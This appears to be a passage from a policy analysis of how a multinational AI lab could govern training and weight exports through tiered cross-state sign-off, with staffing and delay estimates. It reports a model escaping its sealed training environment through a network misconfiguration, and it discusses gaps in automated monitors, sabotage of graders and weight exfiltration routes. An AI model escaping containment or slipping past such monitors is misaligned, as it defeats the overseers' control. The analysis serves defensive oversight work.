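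On 20 September a model exploited a mistake in the network settings to escape its sealed training environment, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. During the pause, the company had its own AI agents attack the training systems and repaired the weaknesses they found. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

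Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed pre-training from November to January to improve its security and its models' alignment. No incident prompted the delay. The company has also begun assessing the safety of major algorithmic advances before using them in training. A joint lab would need a similar assessment, since a new training method could change how a model responds to graders the lab has already approved.

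These pauses are poor evidence of how long foreign sign-off would take. Each company was checking its own work and spent much of the time building monitoring software and repairing security faults. Most of the pauses were also exceptional responses to incidents, whereas a Polish engineer reviewing a French grader in an ordinary week might need a few hours. The pauses are better evidence of what a lab can lose when its safeguards fall behind, although nobody knows whether a second state's reviewers would have noticed the problems earlier.

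OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitors. If a reinforcement learning run uses 70% of its computing to generate attempts, monitoring all of them would add about 14% to the total. A joint lab would probably need such monitoring as well as sign-off, because an approved environment can still turn out to be exploitable.

### Safety cases before a run

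A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that something is safe enough to go ahead. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases, as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Under the guidelines, someone else writes a "dissent report" that looks for holes in the case, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. If a priority alert goes unanswered for too long during training, the run pauses automatically.

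A joint lab could adapt this by having an engineer from another state write the dissent report and giving that state one of the vetoes. By the earlier formula, three independent reviewers asked at the same time take on average about 1.8 times as long as one. The team could prepare most of the case while the previous run was finishing, so review might delay each run by only a few days. The case would have to cover the exact reward model and graders in the signed manifest.

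OpenAI has since put at least part of this into practice. In October it said, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), that it used safety cases to decide whether frontier training could proceed, and that these now included large-scale attacks by its own AI agents on the training systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, acknowledges that its new requirements slow model releases. The company has also proposed common standards that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models crossed set capability thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how to enforce the thresholds and what role governments might have.

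Outsiders have started to examine OpenAI's training too. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four independent assessors, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They can see checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what they are assessing. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, partly to assess whether training gave models a reason to work against their developers. Apollo will publish its conclusions, but its announced role is to report on training rather than approve it. Signatories in a joint lab would need similar access to judge a grader, and they would also need the power to reject the grader.

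## Weight export

Exporting a model puts a second copy somewhere else. The model itself doesn't change, as it would if someone edited its data or graders. For a joint lab, an export is any copy of the weights, or of a model made from them, that ends up on a machine the member states don't guard together. The machine might belong to one state's ministry, an outside evaluator, or a commercial data centre that will offer the model to the public. Remote use isn't an export, because the user receives only the model's answers.

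### Movements inside the guarded computers

Labs move weights around internally all the time. The K2 flagship could always resume from a checkpoint at most 250 steps old, so its run of 450,000 steps must have saved about 1,800 checkpoints. Waiting an hour for a foreign signature on each save would have added 75 days. Engineers also load checkpoints to test them, and reinforcement learning software repeatedly copies the latest weights to the machines that generate attempts. These movements don't give anyone a copy outside the joint guard, so the states could approve the software once, rather than each movement, and keep a log.

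*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI labs against the most capable states, draws a similar boundary. It places every system that needs direct access to the weights in a "weight enclave", a group of isolated computers in a single building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. An export would then usually mean carrying a drive out of the building, which is easy to count and sign for.

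| Movement | How often | Kind of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Saving or loading a checkpoint | Thousands of times per run | One approval for the software, plus a log |
| Encrypted backup at another site | Perhaps daily | One approval for the site and method, then dual control to decrypt |
| Copy for an evaluator, a deployment site or a member state | A few times per model | Dual control each time |

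Backups are a borderline case. If two states each hold half of the encryption key, someone who steals a backup drive can't read it. The lab can then make backups every night and ask for signatures only to decrypt one. However, after a fire, nobody can restore the model until both key holders are available.

Sites in a lab like Project Tapestry exchange weights as part of training, so the export decision is whether to admit a new site. Admitting a site needs the signatures because it will hold the full weights, and its host government could seize the machines. The draft standard would make exchanging weights this way very difficult because it forbids direct network links between enclaves. It mentions carrying updates between sites once a day as a speculative alternative.

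### Why a copy needs two signatures

Notifying the other members later doesn't remedy a leak of the weights, because the lab can't get the leaked copy back. Whoever has it can make more copies within hours, and nobody else can know how many exist. The other members might not learn of a theft, because the original is still in place.

Exporting weights has no effect on the final model, so a lab that sorted changes only by their effect on that model would wrongly put its least reversible step in the lowest tier.

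The rough formula for borderline cases also becomes simpler. Discovering a bad export afterward doesn't limit the harm much, so prior approval saves c × p × H. As an invented example, if one export in 1,000 is harmful (p), signatories catch half of these (c), and a leak is as bad as losing 3,000 days of work (H), approval saves 1.5 days of work per export. The delay to weigh against this saving can be close to zero.

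A lab usually knows about an export weeks in advance, so the signatories can examine the destination and the terms while the model is still training. Once training ends, they only have to confirm that the files match the ones they are approving. Calculating a fingerprint of the K2 flagship's 758 gigabytes for this check would take about 13 minutes at a gigabyte per second.

A lab could require more than two signatures and still keep the delay tolerable. If each state takes an average of two days to answer, approval from all six other members of a seven-state lab would take about five days. Requiring all six would stop two states from covering for each other, but it would also let any member block a copy that another had helped pay for, perhaps because of an unrelated trade dispute. The founding agreement could reduce this risk by settling which members are entitled to copies and on what conditions.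 The signatories would then only check that the conditions were met.

### What the signatories should check

A request to export weights should answer five questions:

- Which model is it? The request should give the fingerprint of the exact files and say whether the model has its usual safeguards. An evaluator may need a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and a leak of that version would do more harm.
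- Where is it going? "The Netherlands" is too vague. The signatories need to know the building and the machines.
- What is it for? An evaluator who only needs to run tests shouldn't get permission to train the model further.
- Who will hold it? One named person should be responsible, and the request should list everyone else with access.
- When must the holder delete it? An evaluator might need it for three weeks, and a deployment site until the next version arrives.

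Deletion is the hardest of these to verify. A witness can watch someone wipe a drive but can't tell whether anyone copied it the week before. It would be better to encrypt the weights so that only particular chips could use them. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to prove their identity and show what software they are running before anyone sends them data. They acknowledge that current chips don't meet these requirements, and that commercial security designs aren't meant to withstand physical attacks. A member state with the machines in its own building would have plenty of time for such an attack.

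A purpose-built site would help. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, describes facilities for running finished models, with one-way data links, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND believes that they could be built today with proven technology, but that their restrictions make them unsuitable for general use. They would suit a defence ministry better than a public chatbot.

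The lab can often avoid exporting the weights. Evaluators can work inside the lab, as some of OpenAI's outside assessors do, and ministries can use the model remotely.

### What AI companies require

Anthropic introduced two-party authorisation for access to model weights in May 2025, as one of more than 100 security controls. This covers more than exports, since someone can access weights without exporting them. The company also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic had earlier recommended that nobody have permanent access to the most critical systems, and that staff instead ask a co-worker for temporary access and give a business reason.

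A joint lab could use the same mechanism but require the second approval to come from another state. Anthropic's measures were mainly a defence against criminals and other non-state attackers, and its policy at the time did not cover insiders compromised by a state.

The draft SL5 standard shows what stricter rules might look like. It calls for two authorised people for operations on weights, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff, but doesn't require them to come from different countries. It also repeats advice from NIST, the US standards agency, to consider rotating these duties so that the same two people don't always approve requests together. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though it notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. Its target date is 2028 or 2029, so it describes what labs may need rather than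 what they do now.

The five security levels behind the name SL5 come from a 2024 report for RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It identified 38 distinct ways to attack a system that holds weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND has since extended the framework to the know-how behind models, which is much harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads. Export signatures can't stop a Dutch engineer from going home after two years with most of what she has learned. But her government would still have to pay for the training run, an expense it would avoid if it had stolen the weights.

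### National export licences

The lab's own approval may not be enough, because a government can require a licence before the weights leave its territory.

The United States no longer has a standing export category for model weights. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created one in January 2025 for unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, and required a licence for every destination, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. The rule could also cover models trained abroad on certain American equipment, so it might have applied to a European lab. The government announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It removed the category on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

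The government can still try to control individual models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

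The department lifted the order on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

Mayer Brown, a law firm, doubts parts of the order's legal basis. The department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and its earlier guidance was that remote access to software isn't an export. But even a doubtful order can stop work while lawyers dispute it. If a joint lab had computers in the United States, a similar order could lock out most of its staff, including the foreign signatories. The lab's members would want a promise from the host government before training starts.

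No licensing times for model weights seem to have been published, so the nearest figures are for other goods and technology. American export licences took an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026). A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to the Commerce Department's loss of about 20% of its staff. Licences for exports to allies may be no quicker. Chip companies reported an average of 76 days for licences to countries such as Canada, Japan and the UK in the first half of 2025, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

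BIS's *Procedures for processing license applications* gives officials 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President. But in CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a think tank's survey of exporters, 56% of respondents reported average waits of more than 180 days. The survey had only 31 substantive responses, and companies with long delays were probably more likely to answer. The official average, however, may be too low if it covers only finished applications, because it would leave out long-delayed applications that are still pending.

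A foreign signature would not delay the export if the lab sought both approvals at once and the licence took longer. If the licence takes 62 days and the signatories take five, the export happens on day 62 with or without the signature. To export the model as soon as it was finished, the lab would need to apply about two months earlier, and it isn't clear that a licensing office would consider weights that don't exist yet. Member states could avoid this wait by agreeing in advance on a general licence for copies sent among themselves. A purely European lab would deal mainly with its own members' licensing offices, which may be faster or slower than the American one.

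### Urgent fixes

Requiring two signatures could be dangerous if a deployed model needs a quick correction. Suppose users discover on a Saturday night that a certain phrase makes the model explain how to build a weapon. Engineers have a fix by Sunday morning, but the signatories are away until Monday. NIST tells organisations to consider this kind of risk before requiring dual authorisation for actions that protect public safety.

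Many fixes don't require new weights for the main model. When Anthropic finds a new jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), one of its remedies is to generate similar examples and use them to train a new classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers. A joint lab could approve such updates in advance for sites that already hold the main model, with a limit on file size so that nobody could use an update to smuggle out the main weights. A site could also return to an earlier approved version or switch off the affected feature while it waits.

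If a new version of the main model is the only option, the lab needs signatories on call. Covering all 168 hours a week takes about five people working normal hours, so two states would need ten, or fewer if people can be on call from home. Their check could be short, because a site that already has one version of the model gains little from getting the next. But they should still confirm that the new version is what the engineers claim, since a tampered one is easier to slip in during an emergency.

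A national licence could still hold up the fix. BIS has an emergency route for exports urgently needed to protect US national security and the safety of life and property, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A fix for a weapons-related flaw might qualify, but one for an ordinary fault probably wouldn't. The lab should ask for a licence that covers later corrections as well as the first copy.

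### Smaller models made from the original

A rule that protects only the original weights would be easy to get around. Engineers can compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, which would shrink the K2 flagship from 758 gigabytes to about 190. They can also train a much smaller model on the original's answers, a method called distillation. The smaller model is usually weaker overall, but it may keep much of the original's ability in a narrow subject.

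Limits on outgoing data protect small models poorly. If a lab allows 100 kilobytes per second out of its guarded computers, the K2 flagship would take 88 days to leak, which gives the lab time to notice. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes and could leak in under two days. Thiergart and colleagues base their limit on the assumption that the protected model is much larger than the data that normally has to leave, and they ask for other controls where it isn't.

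Under the repealed American rule, controlled models made abroad stayed controlled after fine-tuning or compression, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. But a distilled model is a new model with its own training run. Training one with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about a thousandth of the rule's compute threshold, so it would probably have fallen outside the rule, however capable its teacher model was.

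A joint lab could instead require dual control before export for any model that started from the guarded weights or was trained largely on the guarded model's outputs. The lab could exempt derived models that are no better than ones anybody can download, since a state would gain very little by stealing one. The American rule had a similar exemption but compared models by the amount of computing used to train them. A lab should compare what the models can do, including in the subjects that made the original worth guarding.

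This still wouldn't stop a state from doing the distillation itself. At 100 kilobytes per second, nearly 2 billion tokens of answers could leave the lab each day, enough to fine-tune a small model many times over. A ministry with unlimited remote use could therefore train a weaker copy of the model without exporting any weights. The lab would have to cap how many answers each member can collect, and any large increase in the cap should require the same two signatures as a weight export.

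## Estimated cost for a joint lab: every change against a tiered scheme

Cross-national sign-off takes up reviewers' working hours and delays the lab's work, and both effects depend on how many changes the lab makes. No frontier lab seems to publish that number, but open training reports, computing budgets and software teams' records can show whether an assumed number is reasonable.

### How many changes a lab makes

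Developers of open models report some of their experiments. Olmo 3's developers trained 120 small models and did 80 short maths runs to make just two decisions about its data, so they presumably ran many more experiments in total. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, but it gives only the trend. The number rose as OpenAI's researchers used AI coding agents more, though they also had more computing power.

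Spending on computing gives another rough check. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the training runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development computing budget in 2024. The share was 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A rule that slowed only this exploratory work would therefore affect most of a lab's research and development computing budget.

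The OpenAI estimate is the least certain of the three. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the comparison, took the company's total of $5 billion from press reports of investor documents, which included projections for the end of 2024. It also had to assume that OpenAI was spreading some research costs over two years.

MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development computing in a year. If it had spent all of that except the cost of its final runs on 1,000 experiments a week, they would have averaged about $2,100 each. Olmo 3's short runs on maths data cost about $700 each, so a joint lab with MiniMax's budget could probably afford 1,000 experiments a week, even after paying for synthetic data. With OpenAI's 2024 budget, the same number of experiments would average about $87,000 each, so OpenAI probably ran many more.

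There are better figures for code. The company that He and colleagues studied had several hundred engineers and averaged about 1,600 changes a week over 28 months, with far more at the end than at the start. Adams and colleagues report that one AI tool for routine edits at Meta was putting about 3,000 changes a week into use, 59% of them without human revision. So 5,000 changes a week is plausible for a joint lab.

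This estimate could soon be much too low. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. The number of changes they submit is hard to infer from this, because one agent might watch a training run all day while another submits fifty edits. But if each agent submitted one change per working day, together they would submit 150,000 a week.

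### Reviewers for an ordinary week

Suppose that each week a joint lab makes 5,000 code changes, runs 1,000 experiments and makes 500 data edits. Reviewing each takes 20 minutes, and a full-time reviewer has 20 hours a week for reviews after meetings, training and reading up on the project. These numbers and those for the tiered scheme below are all assumptions.

If every change needs a foreign signature, the arithmetic is:

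| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per week | 5,000 + 1,000 + 500 | 6,500 |
| Reviewing time, one other state | 6,500 × 20 minutes | 2,167 hours |
| Reviewers, one other state | 2,167 ÷ 20 | 108 |
| Reviewing time, four other states | 6,500 × 20 minutes × 4 | 8,667 hours |
| Reviewers, four other states | 8,667 ÷ 20 | 433 |

Under the tiered scheme, 20 steps a week need dual control, and the foreign signatory spends eight hours on each. Reviewers from other states also audit a random 5% of everything else.

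| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time on dual-control steps | 20 × 8 hours | 160 hours |
| Remaining changes | 6,500 − 20 | 6,480 |
| Changes audited | 6,480 × 5% | 324 |
| Time on audits | 324 × 20 minutes | 108 hours |
| Total time | 160 + 108 | 268 hours |
| Reviewers | 268 ÷ 20 | 13.4 |

The tiered scheme needs about an eighth as many reviewers as requiring one foreign signature on every change. It also lets a signatory review the most dangerous steps much more closely, with a whole working day for a new reward model instead of 20 minutes.

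Twenty dual-control steps a week is a generous allowance for one model, since most of these steps come up only a few times per model. It leaves room for developing several models at once, for environments with a new grader or tool, and for corrections to scoring rules.

These totals are minimums because they leave reviewers no spare time to keep queues short. If reviewers were busy 80% of the time, the lab would need about 135 of them to get one foreign signature on every change, 542 to get four, and 17 for the tiered scheme.

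The tiered total also leaves out some work. If the signatory from the proposer's own state also spends eight hours on each dual-control step, the scheme needs eight more people, although a careful lab would probably want that review anyway. If other states examine 100 changes a week during the notice period and spend an hour on each, they need five more. With this work included and 80% utilisation, the tiered scheme would take about 33 reviewers, still far fewer than 135.

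Engineers lose time as well. If the author of each change spends ten minutes answering a foreign reviewer's questions, requiring one signature on every change takes 1,083 hours a week, or the working time of about 27 engineers. Under the tiered scheme, authors would answer questions about only 344 changes, which would take about 57 hours a week.

At an assumed $150,000 a year for each reviewer, the basic totals are about $16 million a year for one foreign signature on every change, $65 million for four signatures, and $2 million for the tiered scheme. A lab with MiniMax's computing budget could afford the $16 million, but finding the reviewers might be harder. Seven states would each have to supply about 15 people who can understand frontier training code, and most people with that skill would rather do research.

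The lab could instead spread the reviewing among its own engineers. If each spent five hours a week on it, the tiered scheme would take 54 engineers. Requiring one foreign signature on every change would take more than 430, which might be nearly all the lab has.

### Time added to a model

Even with enough reviewers, changes have to wait for approval. In the earlier example, a 24-hour wait before every 48-hour experiment cut the rate of serial work by a third. Suppose a model takes 40 weeks to develop without sign-off, and for 16 of those weeks each experiment depends on the last. Requiring approval for every experiment would stretch those 16 weeks to 24.

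The tiered scheme avoids nearly all of this delay, because researchers don't wait for approval of experiments they will throw away. They still wait at gates, the points where work on the model can't proceed until a signatory approves. A model might have ten gates: one for the rules for choosing the data mixture, three for the mixtures themselves, two for reward models and graders, two for launching reinforcement learning runs and two for exports. The other dual-control steps needn't delay the model, because the run can usually continue while they await approval.

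If each gate takes three working days and none overlaps with other work, sign-off adds

10 × 3 = 30 working days,

or six weeks. That makes the 40-week project 15% longer. A rule covering every change would have the same gates as well as the eight extra weeks of experiments, so it would add 14 weeks, or 35%.

Six weeks is close to the worst case for gates of this length, because signatories can do much of their reading before a decision is due.

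| Gates that hold up the model | Wait at each | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 working days | 30 working days |
| 10, with most of the review done in advance | 1 working day | 10 working days |
| 5, because the other five overlap with other work | 3 working days | 15 working days |
| 3, because the other seven overlap | 3 working days | 9 working days |
| 10, with four other states signing in parallel | About 6.25 working days | About 62 working days |

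By the earlier formula for parallel signatures, the delay more than doubles when three more states must sign. A lab that wants more than one foreign signature should probably require more than one only for exports, which it can prepare weeks ahead.

Leaving a cluster the size of Olmo 3's idle for all six weeks would waste about $2 million, but a lab can usually give the computers other work. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI required its Astra model to run in more secure research systems. In the following week, the reinforcement learning computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall, which implies that total use dropped by only about 2%.

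This was one week at one company, and a busy cluster doesn't mean research is going well, since a team that can't use its best model may run experiments it cares less about. For a joint lab waiting for sign-off, the main loss would therefore probably be a later release rather than wasted computing.

The delays would be much longer if the lab hired too few reviewers. With 100 reviewers instead of 108, it could approve 6,000 changes a week while engineers submitted 6,500. After 12 weeks, the backlog would reach 6,000 changes, and a new one would wait a week for a reviewer. Adams and colleagues found similar backlogs, with thousands of pending reviews, in some of Meta's large groups.

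### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table varies one input and leaves the rest as they were. It assumes one foreign signature.

| Assumption changed | Reviewers if every change needs a signature | Reviewers under the tiered scheme |
|---|---|---|
| None | 108 | 13 |
| A routine review takes 10 minutes | 54 | 11 |
| A routine review takes an hour | 325 | 24 |
| Reviewers have 10 effective hours a week | 217 | 27 |
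| The audit covers 1% | 108 | 9 |
| The audit covers 20% | 108 | 30 |
| 100 steps a week need dual control | 108 | 45 |

Twenty minutes may be too short for a routine review, because changes are getting bigger. At Meta, the average change a person deployed contained 105.9% more significant lines of code than a year earlier. If review time grew in proportion, requiring a foreign signature on every change would take about 223 reviewers, and the tiered scheme would take about 19.

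The tiered scheme's workload is most sensitive to the number of changes in its top tier. Each extra dual-control step a week adds eight hours of reviewing, or 0.4 of a reviewer. At about 258 steps a week, only 4% of all changes, the tiered scheme would need as many reviewers as giving every change a 20-minute review. In the British financial firms' records, major changes made up about 7% of the total. A joint lab with the same share in its top tier would need 187 reviewers.

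A higher audit rate requires comparatively few extra reviewers. Raising it from 5% to 20% adds 16 reviewers and makes auditors four times as likely to examine any particular change. The lab could also use part of the audit for changes that software rates as risky. Adams and colleagues describe a risk score that could flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents, whereas a random 10% would catch about 10% of them. But a saboteur can try to keep a change's score low, so the lab should still choose much of the sample at random.

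### Ten times as many changes

Suppose AI tools multiply the number of changes by ten, while the number of dual-control steps stays at 20 a week.

| Quantity | Every change needs one foreign signature | Tiered scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed for 20 minutes each | 65,000 | 64,980 × 5% = 3,249 |
| Time on these reviews | 21,667 hours | 1,083 hours |
| Time on dual-control steps | Included above | 160 hours |
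| Total time | 21,667 hours | 1,243 hours |
| Reviewers | 1,083 | 62 |

About 54 of the 62 reviewers in the tiered scheme would be auditors. If four other states had to sign off on every change, the lab would need 4,333 reviewers, far too many for any likely joint lab.

Tenfold growth is plausible. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that developers made about a billion commits (recorded edits, often smaller than a complete change) on GitHub in 2025. By mid-2026 the site was processing 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 rate. The article also reports that human review had become the constraint inside Anthropic, where every reviewer works for the same company.

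A lab might have some time to prepare before its output doubles. At the company He and colleagues studied, engineers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI tools and doubled only after roughly nine months. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of the company's changes. If output doubled, a joint lab would still need 217 reviewers to sign every change, compared with about 19 under the tiered scheme.

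More changes don't bring a proportional increase in research, either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, cautions that the value of the extra code depends on the rest of a researcher's work. It guesses that researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive for research and development to move twice as fast, because progress also depends on computing power.

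METR later found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted much of the report, and the figure for code uses a different starting point. But if a lab did make eight times as many changes to progress only twice as fast, and every change needed a signature, it would need eight times as many reviewers, or about 867.

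The estimate of 62 reviewers depends on the top tier staying small. If dual-control steps also increased tenfold, to 200 a week, the tiered scheme would need 134 reviewers. These steps may increase more slowly, however. OpenAI reports that high-level planning is still a minimal part of its coding agents' output, and that people still decide which ideas to pursue and whether to scale up or deploy a system. Decisions such as fixing a data mixture or releasing weights should therefore increase much less than code edits. The number of new graders is harder to predict, because agents can write them quickly.

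The lab could also cut the audit from 5% to 0.5%, which would bring the total back to about 13 reviewers. Auditors would still check about 325 changes a week, enough to estimate how often software puts changes in the wrong tier. But each harmful change would be a tenth as likely to be audited. This might be acceptable for accidents, but it would make the audit almost useless as a deterrent to sabotage.

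Anthropic already uses software for most of the screening. Mint reports that in August an automated monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions before the agents carried them out, and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people received about 50 of the most serious. If reviewers from another state spent an hour on each of those 50, the lab would need two or three reviewers. It would need about 1,667 if they spent 20 minutes on each of the 100,000.

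Member states could accept the smaller number only if they trusted the software that selected the 50 cases. They would have to approve it jointly and regularly test it with planted examples. Anthropic's figures don't measure how much its monitors miss, and a monitor that detects an agent attacking a network may still miss an engineer subtly altering a grader.

The number of changes is the most important input for staffing because it is the most likely to grow tenfold. If every change needs a signature, the number of reviewers has to grow just as fast. The tiered scheme limits that growth, provided the lab keeps routine work out of the top tier. For delay, the most important input is how many gates overlap with other work. Reducing the number of gates that hold up the model from ten to three saves 21 working days, even if each review takes just as long.

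### Training steps and their tiers

The delays below assume that a signatory takes one to three working days over an important decision. They are estimates for a well-staffed lab.

| Training step | Kind of approval | Reason | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests, and saving or loading checkpoints | One approval for the software, plus a log | These actions neither change the model nor take a copy outside the guarded computers | None |
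| Throwaway experiment | Later notification | The lab deletes the model, and another state can repeat the run | None |
| Edit to shared data or code before the main run | Later notification, then approval of the combined result | Most edits get replaced or revised before the run starts | None for each edit |
| Rules and tests for choosing the data mixture | Prior approval | They can tilt the result without anyone falsifying a score | Up to 3 working days, or none if the signatory reviews them early |
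| Final data mixture, with its code and settings | Dual control on a signed manifest | A few hundred documents might plant a flaw that tests miss | 3 working days per training stage, or about 1 with review source by source |
| Routine restart or rollback | One approval for the procedure | The engineer on duty must be able to act at any hour | None |
| Unplanned change to code or settings during a run | Provisional permission for 48 hours | The lab can return to a checkpoint | None if approved; up to 2 days of training lost if not |
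| New data during a run | Prior approval | A small batch might do lasting harm | 1 to 3 working days for the data, while the run continues |
| New reward model, or a change to a scoring rule or what a grader can read | Dual control | A small edit can alter millions of scores | 1 to 3 working days, with any faulty environment switched off meanwhile |
| New environment of an approved kind | Prior notification | Each batch is a small part of the run | 2 days' notice, usually overlapping with training |
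| Repair to a broken task that leaves its grader and tests alone | Later notification | Leaving the task broken may teach the model to cheat | None |
| Start of a frontier reinforcement learning run | Dual control on the safety case | The run can give the model dangerous habits or abilities | About 3 working days, less if the team prepares the case early |
| Change to the rules for sorting changes | Prior approval | It could move any later change to a lower tier | 1 to 3 working days, rarely on the critical path |
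| Encrypted backup at an approved site | One approval for the site and method, then dual control to decrypt | Nobody can use the copy without both keys | None to make a backup; hours to restore one |
| Weight export | Dual control | Nobody can recall a copy | Close to none if requested weeks ahead, apart from any national licence |
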